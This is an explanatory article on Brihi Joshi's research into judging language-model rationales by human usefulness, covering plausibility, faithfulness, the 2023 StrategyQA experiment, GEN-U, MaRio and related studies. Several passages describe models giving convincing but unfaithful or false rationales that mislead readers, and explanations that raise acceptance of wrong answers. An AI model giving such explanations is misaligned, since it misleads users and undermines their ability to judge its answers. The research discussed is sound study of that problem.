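# Brihi Joshi on judging model explanations by whether they help people

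## What Joshi argues, and what plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness mean

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can write out reasons for its answers. Brihi Joshi and her co-authors argue that those reasons should be judged by what a person can do with them. Reasons can sound convincing but teach the reader nothing, and sometimes they lead the reader into a mistake.

Joshi researches natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, at the University of Southern California (USC), where she started her PhD in August 2021. She describes her field on her website as human-centered AI alignment with an emphasis on personalization, meaning how AI systems can adapt to individual users.

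### One question, followed through the terms

An invented example makes the terms easier to keep straight. An ice cube floats in a glass of water that is full to the brim, and someone asks a model whether the water will spill when the ice melts. The model answers "no" and adds: "Floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water. When the ice melts, it turns into exactly that much water, so the level does not change."

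The added sentences are a *free-text rationale*, an explanation in ordinary sentences that a model writes for its own answer. A *self-rationalizing model* is a language model that produces both an answer and a rationale for it. Some models write the rationale before the answer, which researchers call chain of thought, and others write it afterwards to justify the answer. Here "no" matches the *gold answer*, the correct answer that comes with a dataset of test questions. Some datasets also include a *gold rationale*, the reasoning that a person wrote for that answer.

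*Plausibility* is how convincing people find a rationale as support for the model's answer. The ice rationale is convincing, but a bad one might be too. Suppose the model had answered "yes" and written: "Part of the cube sticks up above the rim. When it melts, that part becomes water too, and it has nowhere to go but over the side." Many readers would accept this, although it is wrong (ice shrinks as it melts, by just enough that the water doesn't overflow). A physics teacher would not accept it, so plausibility depends on who is reading. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example, in which technical terms may convince a layperson while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explicitly defines plausibility as convincingness regardless of whether the model was correct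 or the explanation faithful.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's answer. Suppose the model that correctly answered "no" had seen hundreds of brimming-glass puzzles in training, nearly all with that answer, and had relied on the wording alone. Its rationale would still be convincing and physically correct, but it would be unfaithful because displacement played no part in the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe one way this can happen. Training a text generator on explanations that people wrote teaches it to produce similar explanations, but doesn't guarantee that they reflect how the model reached its answer.

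A faithful explanation can also fail to help its reader. A complete printout of the model's arithmetic would be faithful, but nobody looking at the glass could use it. Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that an explanation may track the decision process and still be too technical or opaque to act on. Plain language alone doesn't solve this. "I said no because questions worded like this one usually have the answer no" is short, readable and, in this story, faithful, but a reader who wants to know about ice learns nothing about it from that explanation.

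That leaves *human utility*, which in the broad sense is what people can do with an explanation that they could not do without it. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, give it a narrower meaning that covers only answering questions correctly. A person answers a question, reads the model's rationale and answers again. Write *y* for the gold answer, *h* for the person's answer beforehand and *r* for the person's answer afterwards. The rationale is then

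- useful if *h* ≠ *y* and *r* = *y*;
- not useful if *r* ≠ *y*;
- unsure if *h* = *y* and *r* = *y*.

If a reader expected a spill, read about displacement and changed their answer to "no", the rationale counts as useful. If the reader knew the answer all along, the rationale counts as "unsure", because the experimenters cannot tell whether it helped. The "not useful" label does not distinguish readers who were wrong throughout from readers who gave up a correct answer because of the rationale about the cube sticking up. All these conditions compare the reader's answers with the correct answer and ignore the model's, so a reader could score well without having understood the model at all.

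### Solving, predicting and judging

A person might read a rationale to solve the task, to predict the model's output, or to judge whether that output is right. These uses are easy to confuse because people commonly call all three "understanding".

The ice example shows how the first two differ. Suppose the next question puts the cube on a wire rack just above a brimming glass. This time the meltwater adds to the water in the glass, which overflows. Someone who has understood the displacement rationale should get that right, and will probably expect the model to answer "yes" too. But if the model is responding to the wording of the puzzle, it will answer "no" again. The rationale would then have helped the reader with the physics but misled them about what the model would answer. An explanation that the model was responding to the wording would have had the opposite effect. *Simulatability*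 is how well someone given an explanation can predict the model's output.

Judging whether an answer is right matters most to people who cannot check it for themselves. They risk *over-reliance*, which is believing a model's answer when it is wrong. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), on which Joshi is third author, gives an example in which a model is asked what time of day a photo reflects. The model answers "noon", and its explanation mentions a clock on a building and shadows that suggest a high sun. The right answer is "afternoon". The explanation leaves out the time on the clock, which would have settled the question, and a reader who cannot see the photo has little reason to doubt the answer.

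The uses overlap in places. A reader who understands why floating ice doesn't change the water level can also tell that "yes" is a wrong answer to the original question. But that works only when the rationale is sound, and a study that measures one use doesn't establish results for the others. A reader could easily confuse the uses when comparing two experiments on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that depend on unstated facts ("Did Aristotle use a laptop?"). Joshi and colleagues tested whether rationales help people answer the questions correctly. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, presented the model to participants as a "robot" and told them to predict its answer to a follow-up question, regardless of what they believed the correct answer was. Explanations improved those predictions, but this neither confirms nor refutes the 2023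 study, because the participants were doing a different task.

Joshi and colleagues describe their set-up as "forward simulation-like", which is confusing because forward simulation is the established name for testing whether someone can predict a model's output. Joshi and colleagues instead score responses against the correct answer.

### Where the distinctions come from

For the idea of forward simulation, they cite *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), in which Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers largely judged interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it". Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted explicit tests, involving people where possible. The most demanding tests involve people using a real application. For instance, a system that gives homework hints should raise students' scores on a later test. Less demanding tests give lay people a simplified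 task. One of these is forward simulation, in which a person uses an input and an explanation to work out the model's output, whether or not that output is true. The least demanding tests involve no people and compute a formal proxy for an explanation's quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought these most appropriate where experiments with people had already validated the kind of model in question. The 2023 study gives lay people simple questions, but in spirit it is closer to the homework example than to forward simulation, because it tests whether the person ends up with the right answer.

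Jacovi and Goldberg insist that researchers name the property they are measuring. They argue that people cannot rate faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation, and that human ratings therefore measure plausibility. They worry most about a judge who reads a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and wrongly takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. Because they expect no method to be perfectly faithful, they want degrees of faithfulness and a way to tell when an explanation is faithful enough for practical use.

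Jacovi and Goldberg also show that explanations can help people do better without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights words in the input as the supposed reasons for the model's output. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. The nicer-looking highlights go with the correct outputs, so users who trust them do better at their task, but the highlights reveal nothing about how the model decided. By the same argument, even a very high score on Joshi's measure of human utility would be no evidence that a rationale reflects how the model works.

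*Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues, 2022) found that people's ratings of explanations did not reflect usefulness either, though it measured usefulness to another model, not to people. Kunz and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-2, an early language model, to write explanations. One version only explained, and the other was self-rationalizing. On a set of commonsense questions, raters judged the reasoning valid 28.5% of the time for the explain-only version and 10.7% of the time for the self-rationalizing one. The researchers then gave the explanations to BERT, another language model, to help it pick the right answers. After some training on each kind of explanation, BERT scored 46.0% with the explain-only version's text and 46.8% with the self-rationalizing version's.

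So explanations with very different ratings were almost equally useful to BERT. Kunz and colleagues suspect that even the nonsense helped, by introducing new words that hinted at other possible answers. Three of the paper's four authors did the rating, and no person used the explanations for a task. The result is suggestive for Joshi's argument because it gives a reason to doubt that ratings can replace a test of use, but it cannot show what ratings miss when the user is a person.

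### How much of this is Joshi's

Joshi names co-authors for every paper in *publications*, the list on her website, and marks herself and Ziyi Liu as equal first authors of the 2023 study, which has nine authors. That study is the strongest basis for attributing a position to her. In it, Joshi and colleagues write that plausibility "only aims to capture human judgement" of whether a rationale supports the model's answer. They add that researchers had done little to evaluate the practical advantages of rationales to lay people, and they call for a shift towards doing so. They have in mind people trying to solve a task, whose needs differ from those of someone who supervises a model and has to decide when to believe it or where it might fail.

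A talk from the same year does not fill the gap, because the USC-Amazon Center's event page has a schedule and photographs but no recording or slides. The programme of the Center's *Fall 2023 Kickoff Meeting* (2023) lists Joshi on October 12 with "Human-grounded Operationalization of Model Explanations"; her own site has "Human-Centred" in place of "Human-grounded". The title fits the 2023 study well enough, but it does not support any further conclusions.

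Extending her position to oversight therefore means reconstructing it from later joint papers that she did not lead. In one, He and colleagues study people who must decide whether to believe a model, which is close to a supervisor's problem. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), by Lee, Liu and colleagues, with Joshi fourth of seven authors, is further from that problem. They argue that claims about a model's inner workings should be open to refutation, hold up across repeated runs, and predict what the model will do. They focus on mechanisms and treat faithfulness as worth achieving, so Joshi's co-authorship is some evidence against crediting her with the view that a useful explanation need not be faithful.

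## The 2023 study: do rationales help people answer questions?

Joshi and colleagues first define human utility as how much better people do at a task with a rationale than without one, or P(*r* = *y*) − P(*h* = *y*) in the earlier notation. It falls whenever a rationale leads someone to abandon a correct answer. For the main experiment, they replace this measure with the three labels: useful (wrong, then right), unsure (right both times) and not useful (wrong at the end). The labels let them sort individual rationales, but the original difference can't be calculated from the shares of the three labels.

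### Which questions, and for whom

Joshi and colleagues wanted questions where a rationale might supply something the reader lacks. So they set aside commonsense questions and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), though researchers often use both to study rationales. They argue that people already did better than models on both tasks, so a rationale could only build trust or reflect the model's reasoning. They also wanted little room for subjective judgement and plenty of gold rationales for training. They chose StrategyQA and OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

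StrategyQA may not meet their first condition. In *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021), the paper that introduced the dataset, its creators answered 100 of the questions themselves and got 87% right, while the models in the 2023 study got between 57% and 67%. But the creators could search Wikipedia and reveal the reasoning steps for any question, and most of their errors still came from failing to find evidence. The crowdworkers in the 2023 study spent an average of 37 seconds on a task. The condition may well hold for them, but Joshi and colleagues don't report how often the workers were right before reading a rationale, so the study doesn't show it.

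Because the study left out commonsense questions, it also missed one way rationales can do harm. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write arguments for and against answers to 100 such questions, and asked people to rate how likely each answer was on a five-point scale. Compared with ratings given without any argument, arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point, and arguments against lowered the ratings of correct answers by more than a point. A changed rating is a milder effect than a changed answer, but it occurred even though people were judging everyday situations in which they hardly needed a model's help.

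### The experiment and its results

Joshi and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Candidates had to pass qualification tests, and the researchers removed anyone who finished in under five seconds. Workers answered each question before and after reading the rationale, and saw the model's answer only if the rationale revealed it. Five workers answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer.

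The rationales came from three language models. GPT-3, from OpenAI, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was given six examples in its prompt. T5-3B had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 128 examples. T5-Large was the smallest, with 770 million, but was trained on the full training set. All three are now obsolete, so the percentages below are no guide to how useful a current model's rationales would be.

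| Rationales from | Useful | Unsure | Not useful | People right at the end | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 20.3% | 53.9% | 25.8% | 74.2% | 60.0% |
| T5-3B | 18.1% | 46.7% | 35.2% | 64.8% | 56.7% |
| T5-Large | 15.1% | 40.8% | 44.1% | 55.9% | 67.0% |
| All three | 17.8% | 47.2% | 35.0% | 65.0% | – |

These are the StrategyQA results. The paper does not give the share of people who were right at the end, so that column adds the useful and unsure shares.

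T5-Large was the most accurate model, but its rationales helped readers least. Its readers scored 11 points lower than the model, so they would have done better to accept its answers. GPT-3's readers scored 14 points higher than GPT-3. It is unclear what caused this reversal, because the study compared only three models, which differed in size, training and prompting. Still, the result is a clear counterexample to the assumption that a more accurate model gives more helpful rationales.

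The "not useful" column is harder to interpret. Joshi and colleagues describe these rationales as misleading people into the wrong answer, but the label also includes people who were wrong both before and after seeing the rationale. People in the "unsure" group were right both times, so they cancel out of the difference the study started from, which equals the useful share minus the misled share. The paper reports only the useful share. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures an explanation's behavioral value with the same kind of difference, accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it.

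The table still limits how much the rationales could have changed people's accuracy, though the paper does not calculate those limits. If every GPT-3 rationale in the "not useful" column had left a wrong answer unchanged, GPT-3's rationales would have raised accuracy by 20.3 points. If all of those rationales had instead misled a majority that started out right, accuracy would have fallen by 5.5 points. For T5-Large, the same calculation gives a range from a gain of 15.1 points to a loss of 29.0.

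Comparing the models narrows the range. All the percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 458, the size of the test set, so workers evidently saw each model's rationales for the same questions. Before GPT-3's rationales appeared, the majority was right on at least 53.9% of them. It is reasonable to assume the majority did about as well before T5-Large's rationales appeared, because nobody had read any rationales yet. With T5-Large's rationales, accuracy was 55.9%, so on that assumption they raised it by about two points at most and may have lowered it by many more. Answering "no" to every question would have scored around 53%, judging by the balance of answers in the questions from which the researchers drew their test set.

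The paper doesn't report how many people the rationales misled and how many they merely failed to convince. But Joshi and colleagues released a file with people's answers before and after each rationale, so anyone can count both groups exactly.

The results were worse on OpenBookQA, where 15.3% of rationales were useful and 54.9% were not useful. The comparison with the models is less reliable for this dataset because the paper gives T5-Large's accuracy as 65.7% in one place and 70.2% in another.

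### Looking for a cheaper measure

Experiments like this are slow and expensive, so Joshi and colleagues checked whether existing scores could replace them. One candidate was whether the model had answered the question correctly. They measured how strongly this was related to the three labels using Theil's U, which ranges from 0, when knowing one category doesn't help predict the other, to 1, when it determines the other. For StrategyQA, U was 0.035 overall, 0.111 for GPT-3 alone, and 0.005 for T5-Large alone.

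They also tested whether usefulness was related to similarity to the gold rationale, which they scored with BERTScore, a program that compares the meaning of two texts. The correlation ratio, which reflects how far the average similarity differs between useful, unsure and not useful rationales, was 0.041. Both this and the Theil's U value are close to zero, and because they are different statistics, the slightly higher number doesn't show that similarity is the better guide.

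Surprisingly, rationales for wrong answers often did not lead readers to those answers. People who read GPT-3's rationales answered 74.2% of questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for GPT-3 itself, so on at least 14% of all questions people were right where the model was wrong. With T5-Large, people were wrong on at least 11% of the questions although the model was right. Readers seem to have taken facts from the rationales and drawn their own conclusions. One question asked whether the gods Apollo and Baldur share similar interests. The rationale described Apollo as the god of the sun and the arts and Baldur as the god of light and peace, but included no conclusion about their interests. The majority of readers answered "no", although the gold answer is "yes".

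The labels probably account for some of the weak relation. When a worker answers correctly after reading a rationale, whether it is labeled useful or unsure depends on what the worker knew beforehand, which a score based only on the model's output can't reflect. It would be fairer to test whether accuracy or similarity predicts useful rationales among people who started out wrong.

Joshi and colleagues also looked at the rationales' own features. Workers marked each StrategyQA rationale, yes or no, for eight properties:

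- grammaticality;
- validity, meaning that its facts are right;
- coherence, meaning that it contains no irrelevant inventions;
- conciseness, meaning that it contains no redundant information;
- novelty, meaning that it adds information to the question;
- leakage, meaning that it gives the answer away;
- association, meaning that it supports the model's answer;
- contrast, meaning that it separates that answer from the alternatives.

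The researchers then fitted a statistical model to see which properties of the rationales were linked to people ending up with the right answer, allowing for differences between questions, differences between language models, and whether people had been right at first. No single property made much difference. Converted from the log odds in the paper, the estimated chance of a good outcome was about 36% for factually valid rationales and 33% for invalid ones. For novelty, it was lower for rationales that added information (33%) than for those that didn't (37%). Rationales with every property except coherence and association reached about 53%. Joshi and colleagues infer that readers can generally ignore irrelevant made-up information. They also note that a rationale that supports the model's answer doesn't help when that answer is wrong.

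These estimates are weak evidence. Among the ten pairs of properties that raised the odds most, every effect was smaller than its reported standard deviation. The workers also disagreed about the ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged between 0.17 and 0.27 depending on the source of the rationales. For the conciseness of T5-Large's rationales, it was 0.10. Joshi and colleagues write in the abstract that conciseness and novelty correlate with human utility, but such ratings can't support that claim. They concede that nobody can yet estimate the properties reliably without human raters, and instead test whether a rationale helps with related questions.

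### Right answers for bad reasons

One of the paper's examples of a useful rationale is false. The question is whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, and the gold answer is "yes". The rationale begins, "The Harlem Renaissance began in the late 1600's", and adds that Capone was born in 1888. The movement belongs to the 1920s, and Capone was born in 1899. But anyone who believes the rationale's dates will still conclude that he could have read the works. The rationale counts as useful because the majority changed a wrong answer to a right one, which is all the definition requires.

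When the same reader is asked whether Isaac Newton, who died in 1727, could have read those works, the rationale leads them to wrongly answer yes.

The label fits badly with the reason Joshi and colleagues give for choosing these datasets, which was to study rationales that transfer knowledge. A reader who now misdates the Harlem Renaissance by more than two centuries knows less than before, despite answering correctly. One could still consistently defend the label, because the study measures help with a particular question and this reader did get help. But the definition needs at least a check on whether the rationale is true. Questions that reuse the same facts, like the one about Newton, would catch some of these cases.

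A rationale can also help by giving the answer away. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, using two collections of rationales that people had written for commonsense questions. They showed raters a rationale and the answer options but hid the question. Raters still picked the correct answer 43% of the time for one collection, CoS-E, and 78% for the other, ECQA. ECQA's rationales usually explained something as well, but many of CoS-E's did not. For a question about where to find a cheap book, the entire CoS-E rationale was "discount shop retail shop". Sun and colleagues sorted 1,221 CoS-E rationales by hand and found that about 45% leaked the answer and added no background knowledge.

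Under the 2023 definition, a rationale that leaks the model's answer is useful whenever it corrects someone. The problem is worse on StrategyQA, where a leak leaves only one of two options. In the property analysis, grammatical text that leaked the answer had the largest positive effect of any pair of properties, though the estimate was very uncertain. GPT-3's rationales also leaked the model's answer more often than the T5 models' rationales did, which may be part of why they looked more useful. Leakage can't fully explain their usefulness, because people who simply followed GPT-3's answers would have been right 60% of the time, and people who read its rationales were right 74% of the time. But some of those readers must have already known the answer. To find out what the reasons added, the researchers would have needed a group that saw the model's answer without a rationale.

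### Answering twice

The study also had no control group that answered twice without reading a rationale in between. People sometimes change their answers when asked again, particularly if they were guessing. Suppose workers know the answers to half the questions and toss a coin each time for the rest. They would go from wrong to right on 12.5% of questions, end up wrong on 25% and be right both times on 62.5%. The study's labels would count the 12.5% as cases where a rationale was useful, even though the workers had read none.

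Real people mostly repeat their guesses, so this exaggerates the problem. But workers did guess a lot. Before they read a rationale, their agreement was only 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, which Joshi and colleagues attribute to questions about facts that a worker may not know. When five workers split three to two, the label flips if one of the three changes their answer.

The instructions may also have pushed workers to change their answers. They included worked examples, as well as notices meant to make sure that workers used the explanations. In one example, a worker first says that surgery cannot prevent an existential crisis, then reads that surgery can help people find meaning in their lives, and changes the answer to "yes" because the explanation indicates it. Workers who followed that example would go along with good and bad rationales alike, so the study may overstate how much both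 kinds influence people in ordinary life.

Even so, the rationales clearly affected people's answers. Agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.47 after people read GPT-3's rationales, which new random guesses would not produce. It rose to 0.30 with T5-3B and only to 0.24 with T5-Large. The comparison between models is also more reliable than the raw shares, because second thoughts and eagerness to comply should affect the results for all three in much the same way. People who read GPT-3's rationales finished 18 points ahead of those who read T5-Large's on the same questions. The finding that some rationales help people far more than others is therefore fairly secure, though the figure of 17.8% useful is not.

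Later experiments have used designs closer to what was missing. *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (2026), for example, randomly assigned master's students at a German university to three groups, which all took the same multiple-choice test twice. One group had no output from GPT-4o, and another had it only on the second try. Comparing these two groups can separate the effect of the output from the effect of a second try.

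### With newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Hong and Roth (2026) also used StrategyQA, but asked participants to predict the model's answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did include a group that saw answers without explanations, but asked participants to judge whether a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems were right. Explanations arguing for the answer raised acceptance of correct answers from 60.9% to 75.0%. Based on the paper's other figures, they also raised acceptance of wrong answers by about five percentage points.

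*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides the closest newer evidence on solving the task. It used questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while people who also saw an explanation from a language model got 72.5%. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the explanation recovered from the error 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the answer. A leaked answer cannot account for the difference, since both groups had the answer. But an LSAT question contains everything needed to solve it, so a reader can check the explanation against the text, whereas the reader in the Al Capone example had to rely on the rationale for the dates.

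## Measuring usefulness by proxy, and for different readers

Repeating the 2023 experiment with a newer model would require paying for all the workers' answers again. Lay workers also found the task hard to grasp, so Joshi and colleagues needed several rounds to reach good agreement. Training a model to write more useful rationales would be harder still, because each new rationale it produces during training needs a score, and people can't supply scores that fast.

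The model's accuracy and the similarity to a gold rationale had turned out to be poor guides to an explanation's usefulness, so Joshi and colleagues checked whether readers could answer related questions after reading the explanation.

### Questions that test what carries over

They used three kinds of generalization question:

- A *rephrased* question means the same as the original. "Was Iggy Pop named after his father?" becomes "Was Iggy Pop's name derived from his father?"
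- A *counterfactual* question relies on the same facts but has the opposite answer. "Can the Moscow Kremlin fit inside Disney Land?" (yes, 68 acres against 85) becomes "Is the Moscow Kremlin bigger than Disney Land?"
- A *similar reasoning* question reuses one step of the reasoning or applies it to something else. "Can vitamin C rich fruits be bad for health?" becomes "Can oranges be bad for health?"

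GPT-3 drafted the questions and answers, and three workers checked each one. Workers then answered a generalization question, read the rationale for the original question, and answered again. As before, their answers were scored against the correct answer rather than the model's.

The table shows how often people were right after reading a rationale, with all three models' rationales combined. The columns group the rationales by how they had done on the original question.

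| Generalization question | After useful rationales | After unsure rationales | After not-useful rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | 72.3% | 90.5% | 24.3% |
| Counterfactual | 68.2% | 55.0% | 39.3% |
| Similar reasoning | 45.7% | 71.8% | 38.5% |

The gap between useful and not-useful rationales is widest for rephrased questions, but it is also least informative there. A rationale is "not useful" if most people ended up with the wrong answer to the original question. People who got the original wrong will probably get its paraphrase wrong too, so the gap would appear even if nobody had learned anything from the rationales.

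Counterfactual questions are a better check because a reader who only picked up the answer "yes" from a rationale will get them wrong. But a reader's mistaken belief still affects the answers to both the original and counterfactual questions. For example, someone who thinks the Kremlin is too big to fit inside Disney Land will also say that it is bigger than Disney Land.

Similar reasoning questions come closest to testing whether the reader learned something, and on these the gap shrinks to 7 points. It was 15 points for GPT-3's rationales, 5 for T5-3B's and less than 2 for T5-Large's. Even after useful rationales, people did slightly worse than chance on these yes/no questions. This is weaker evidence against the rationales than it seems, because a rationale can only count as useful if most people first got the original question wrong, so the useful ones tend to cover subjects where people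 guessed poorly. The high figure for unsure rationales probably reflects what those readers already knew.

Joshi and colleagues plot the change in each group's accuracy, which is a fairer measure. Useful rationales improved people's answers to the new questions, while not-useful ones often made them worse. On questions that required similar reasoning, useful rationales also helped more than unsure ones. Joshi and colleagues conclude that useful rationales transfer knowledge, which the final accuracies support reasonably well for GPT-3 but hardly at all for T5-Large.

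### Replacing the reader with a model

GEN-U puts a pair of small language models in the reader's place. Joshi and colleagues trained two versions of T5-Base on StrategyQA. One sees only the generalization question, and the other also sees the rationale for the original question. Each generalization question then gets a score:

- −1 if the model that sees the rationale is wrong;
- 0 if both models are right;
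- 1 if only the model that sees the rationale is right.

GEN-U is the commonest of these scores. Take the earlier rationale about floating ice, which explains that the meltwater fills exactly the space the ice took up. Here are five invented generalization questions with invented results:

| Question | Correct answer | Without rationale | With rationale | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a floating ice cube make a full glass spill as it melts? | No | Yes | No | 1 |
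| Does the water level stay the same when floating ice melts? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Will a full pond overflow when the ice floating on it melts? | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| Will a full glass overflow when ice on a rack above it melts? | Yes | Yes | No | −1 |
| Will a full bucket overflow when a floating icicle melts? | No | Yes | No | 1 |

The most common score is 1, so GEN-U is 1. The rationale caused the mistake about the rack, but that mistake doesn't affect the result. If the model had been right about the pond without the rationale, there would be two 0s and two 1s, and Joshi and colleagues don't explain how to break a tie. A score of −1 is ambiguous in the same way as the "not useful" label, because the model may have been wrong without the rationale too.

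The association between GEN-U and the human labels was 0.227 on Theil's U, compared with 0.035 for the model's accuracy. A value of 0.227 means that knowing one of the two removes about 23% of the uncertainty about the other. That is a clear improvement, but Joshi and colleagues describe the correlation as still low. Some of it may also come from the design, because GEN-U includes rephrased questions, and a model that answers a paraphrase is more or less answering the original. Leaving those questions out would show how much of the association depends on generalizing to different questions.

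GEN-U still requires human labor. Workers had to check the generalization questions, including 9,659 for the training set. But each generalization question is tied to an original question rather than to a particular rationale, so researchers can reuse it for any number of rationales.

### Training on the score

Joshi and colleagues then used GEN-U to retrain T5-Large, the model with the least helpful rationales. Their method, Quark, has the model write rationales, sorts them by score, and adds a marker for the score to the training text. The model learns to associate each marker with rationales of that quality, so researchers can then ask for good rationales by supplying the marker for the highest score.

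They tested the retrained model's rationales on people. The percentages correspond to these numbers of questions out of 458:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful rationales | 15.1% (69) | 17.0% (78) | +9 |
| Unsure | 40.8% (187) | 42.8% (196) | +9 |
| Not useful | 44.1% (202) | 40.2% (184) | −18 |
| Model right | 67.0% (307) | 65.1% (298) | −9 |

Readers answered 18 more questions correctly, while the model answered nine fewer correctly. The change helps if people use the rationale to work out the answer, but hurts if they just copy the model's answer. Readers got 274 questions right in total, still fewer than the model and well short of the 340 that people got right with GPT-3's rationales.

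The improvement may be due to chance. If the two rounds were independent samples, chance alone would produce a difference of at least 18 questions almost a quarter of the time. Because both rounds used the same questions, a paired test would be more appropriate and might give a firmer result, but Joshi and colleagues report no significance test. They also have no comparison model given the same extra training with a different reward, so even a real improvement might not be due to GEN-U.

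### Rewarding other qualities

Joshi is the second author of a paper that applied Quark to several rewards at once. Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, call their method MaRio. It rewards four things:

- plausibility, which a model trained to judge commonsense statements scores;
- diversity, meaning that the rationale doesn't repeat itself;
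- consistency with the gold answer;
- correctness of the model's own answer.

Plausibility is thus one of the rewards, but it has a different meaning here. Ramnath and colleagues call a rationale plausible if it makes sense on its own, so "Cows can fly" is implausible whatever answer it supports. Their consistency reward is closer to human utility. It equals the probability that a model gives the gold answer after seeing the rationale, minus the probability without it. The 2023 study began with the same subtraction, but for people instead of a model.

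Three annotators per question compared MaRio's rationales with those of a T5-Large model that had received only ordinary training. The majority preferred MaRio's in 66.6% to 83.2% of cases, depending on the dataset. But the annotators saw the correct answer alongside the two rationales, so their preferences can't show whether either rationale would have helped someone find it. Ramnath and colleagues list human utility among their goals for future work.

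They also explain well what goes wrong when a reward is weak. In one experiment, they rewarded rationales that a larger model judged to be factually correct. Asked whether a snow leopard can swim, the trained model wrote twice that the snow leopard is a cat. When the researchers also rewarded variety, the rationales became incomplete. Asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to get hypothermia, the model only defined hypothermia.

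GEN-U could fail in a similar way, since text that helps T5-Base might not help a person. Kunz and colleagues had already found that BERT performed almost equally well with two sets of explanations that people rated very differently. The human test after the GEN-U training is therefore important, even if the gain it found was small.

### Useful to whom?

GEN-U gives each rationale a single score, regardless of who reads it. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) studied how well explanations suit readers with different levels of education. They assembled 13,392 "why" questions, such as why leaves change color in the fall, and prompted language models to write explanations for people with an elementary school, high school or graduate education. These explanations answer the question directly rather than justifying a separate answer, so they aren't rationales in the strict sense.

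In one experiment, participants acted as educators. They read GPT-4's explanations for 400 of the questions without knowing the intended education level, and chose the level each explanation suited. The majority choice matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Participants judged most of the explanations to be at high school level. A readability formula also placed most of them between high school and college difficulty, although GPT-4 used harder words for more educated readers.

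The match was 79% for explanations that the researchers had collected from the web, covering 40 questions. The paper calls these "lay human-curated", but two of the researchers chose each one, looking in research papers for graduate-level explanations and on a Reddit forum for simple ones. They gave GPT-4 a single prompt. The result shows that people can find suitable explanations if they look in the right places, and that naming the audience was not enough to make a 2023 version of GPT-4 produce them. It is weak evidence about what a current model would do, or what GPT-4 could have done with a better prompt.

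The other experiment asked people about their own needs. The participants were adults with no formal qualifications, adults with a high school education, and graduates in physics and psychology. For each of 40 questions, five people from each background said whether the explanation introduced a concept new to them and, if so, whether it connected to something they already knew. An explanation counted as informative if both answers were yes. People who found nothing new got a more advanced version, and people who couldn't connect the new concept to anything got a simpler one.

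On average, the web explanations were informative 20% more often than GPT-4's in relative terms (for example, 60% against 50%). This gap appeared even though Joshi, He and colleagues used GPT-4 explanations that the "educators" had already matched to the right level. GPT-4's graduate-level explanations were informative to physics graduates for only 19% of questions. Some of this low rate is unavoidable, because an explanation can't introduce a new concept to someone who already knows the answer.

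These learners reported their own gain and took no test. The Al Capone reader from the 2023 study, after reading that the Harlem Renaissance began in the late 1600s, could sincerely say that this was new and fitted with what they knew. The *ELI-WHY* measure would count that explanation as informative, and only a test would reveal the error.

### When researchers test the learners

Several randomized trials of AI tutors in 2026 did measure scores or grades. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave students practice questions for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. After an hour of tutoring, the students answered new questions without help. Those with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched unrelated videos instead, and about as much as those with human tutors.

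Northcutt and colleagues also had expert tutors compare the AI tutors' lesson plans, and the experts tended to prefer those by Anthropic's models. But among the strongest quarter of students on the mathematics questions, four of the five highest average gains came with Google's Gemini models. This comparison was exploratory and covered only some of the students, but it suggests that expert approval is a poor substitute for measuring what students learn.

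Writing for Google DeepMind, Ghahramani (2026) announced in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* a trial in Sierra Leone that randomly assigned half of 48 mathematics classrooms to use Gemini for eight weeks. The technical report, Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), gives a gain of 0.26 standard deviations on tests that an outside organization designed and ran, which would move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Students who started stronger in mathematics gained more.

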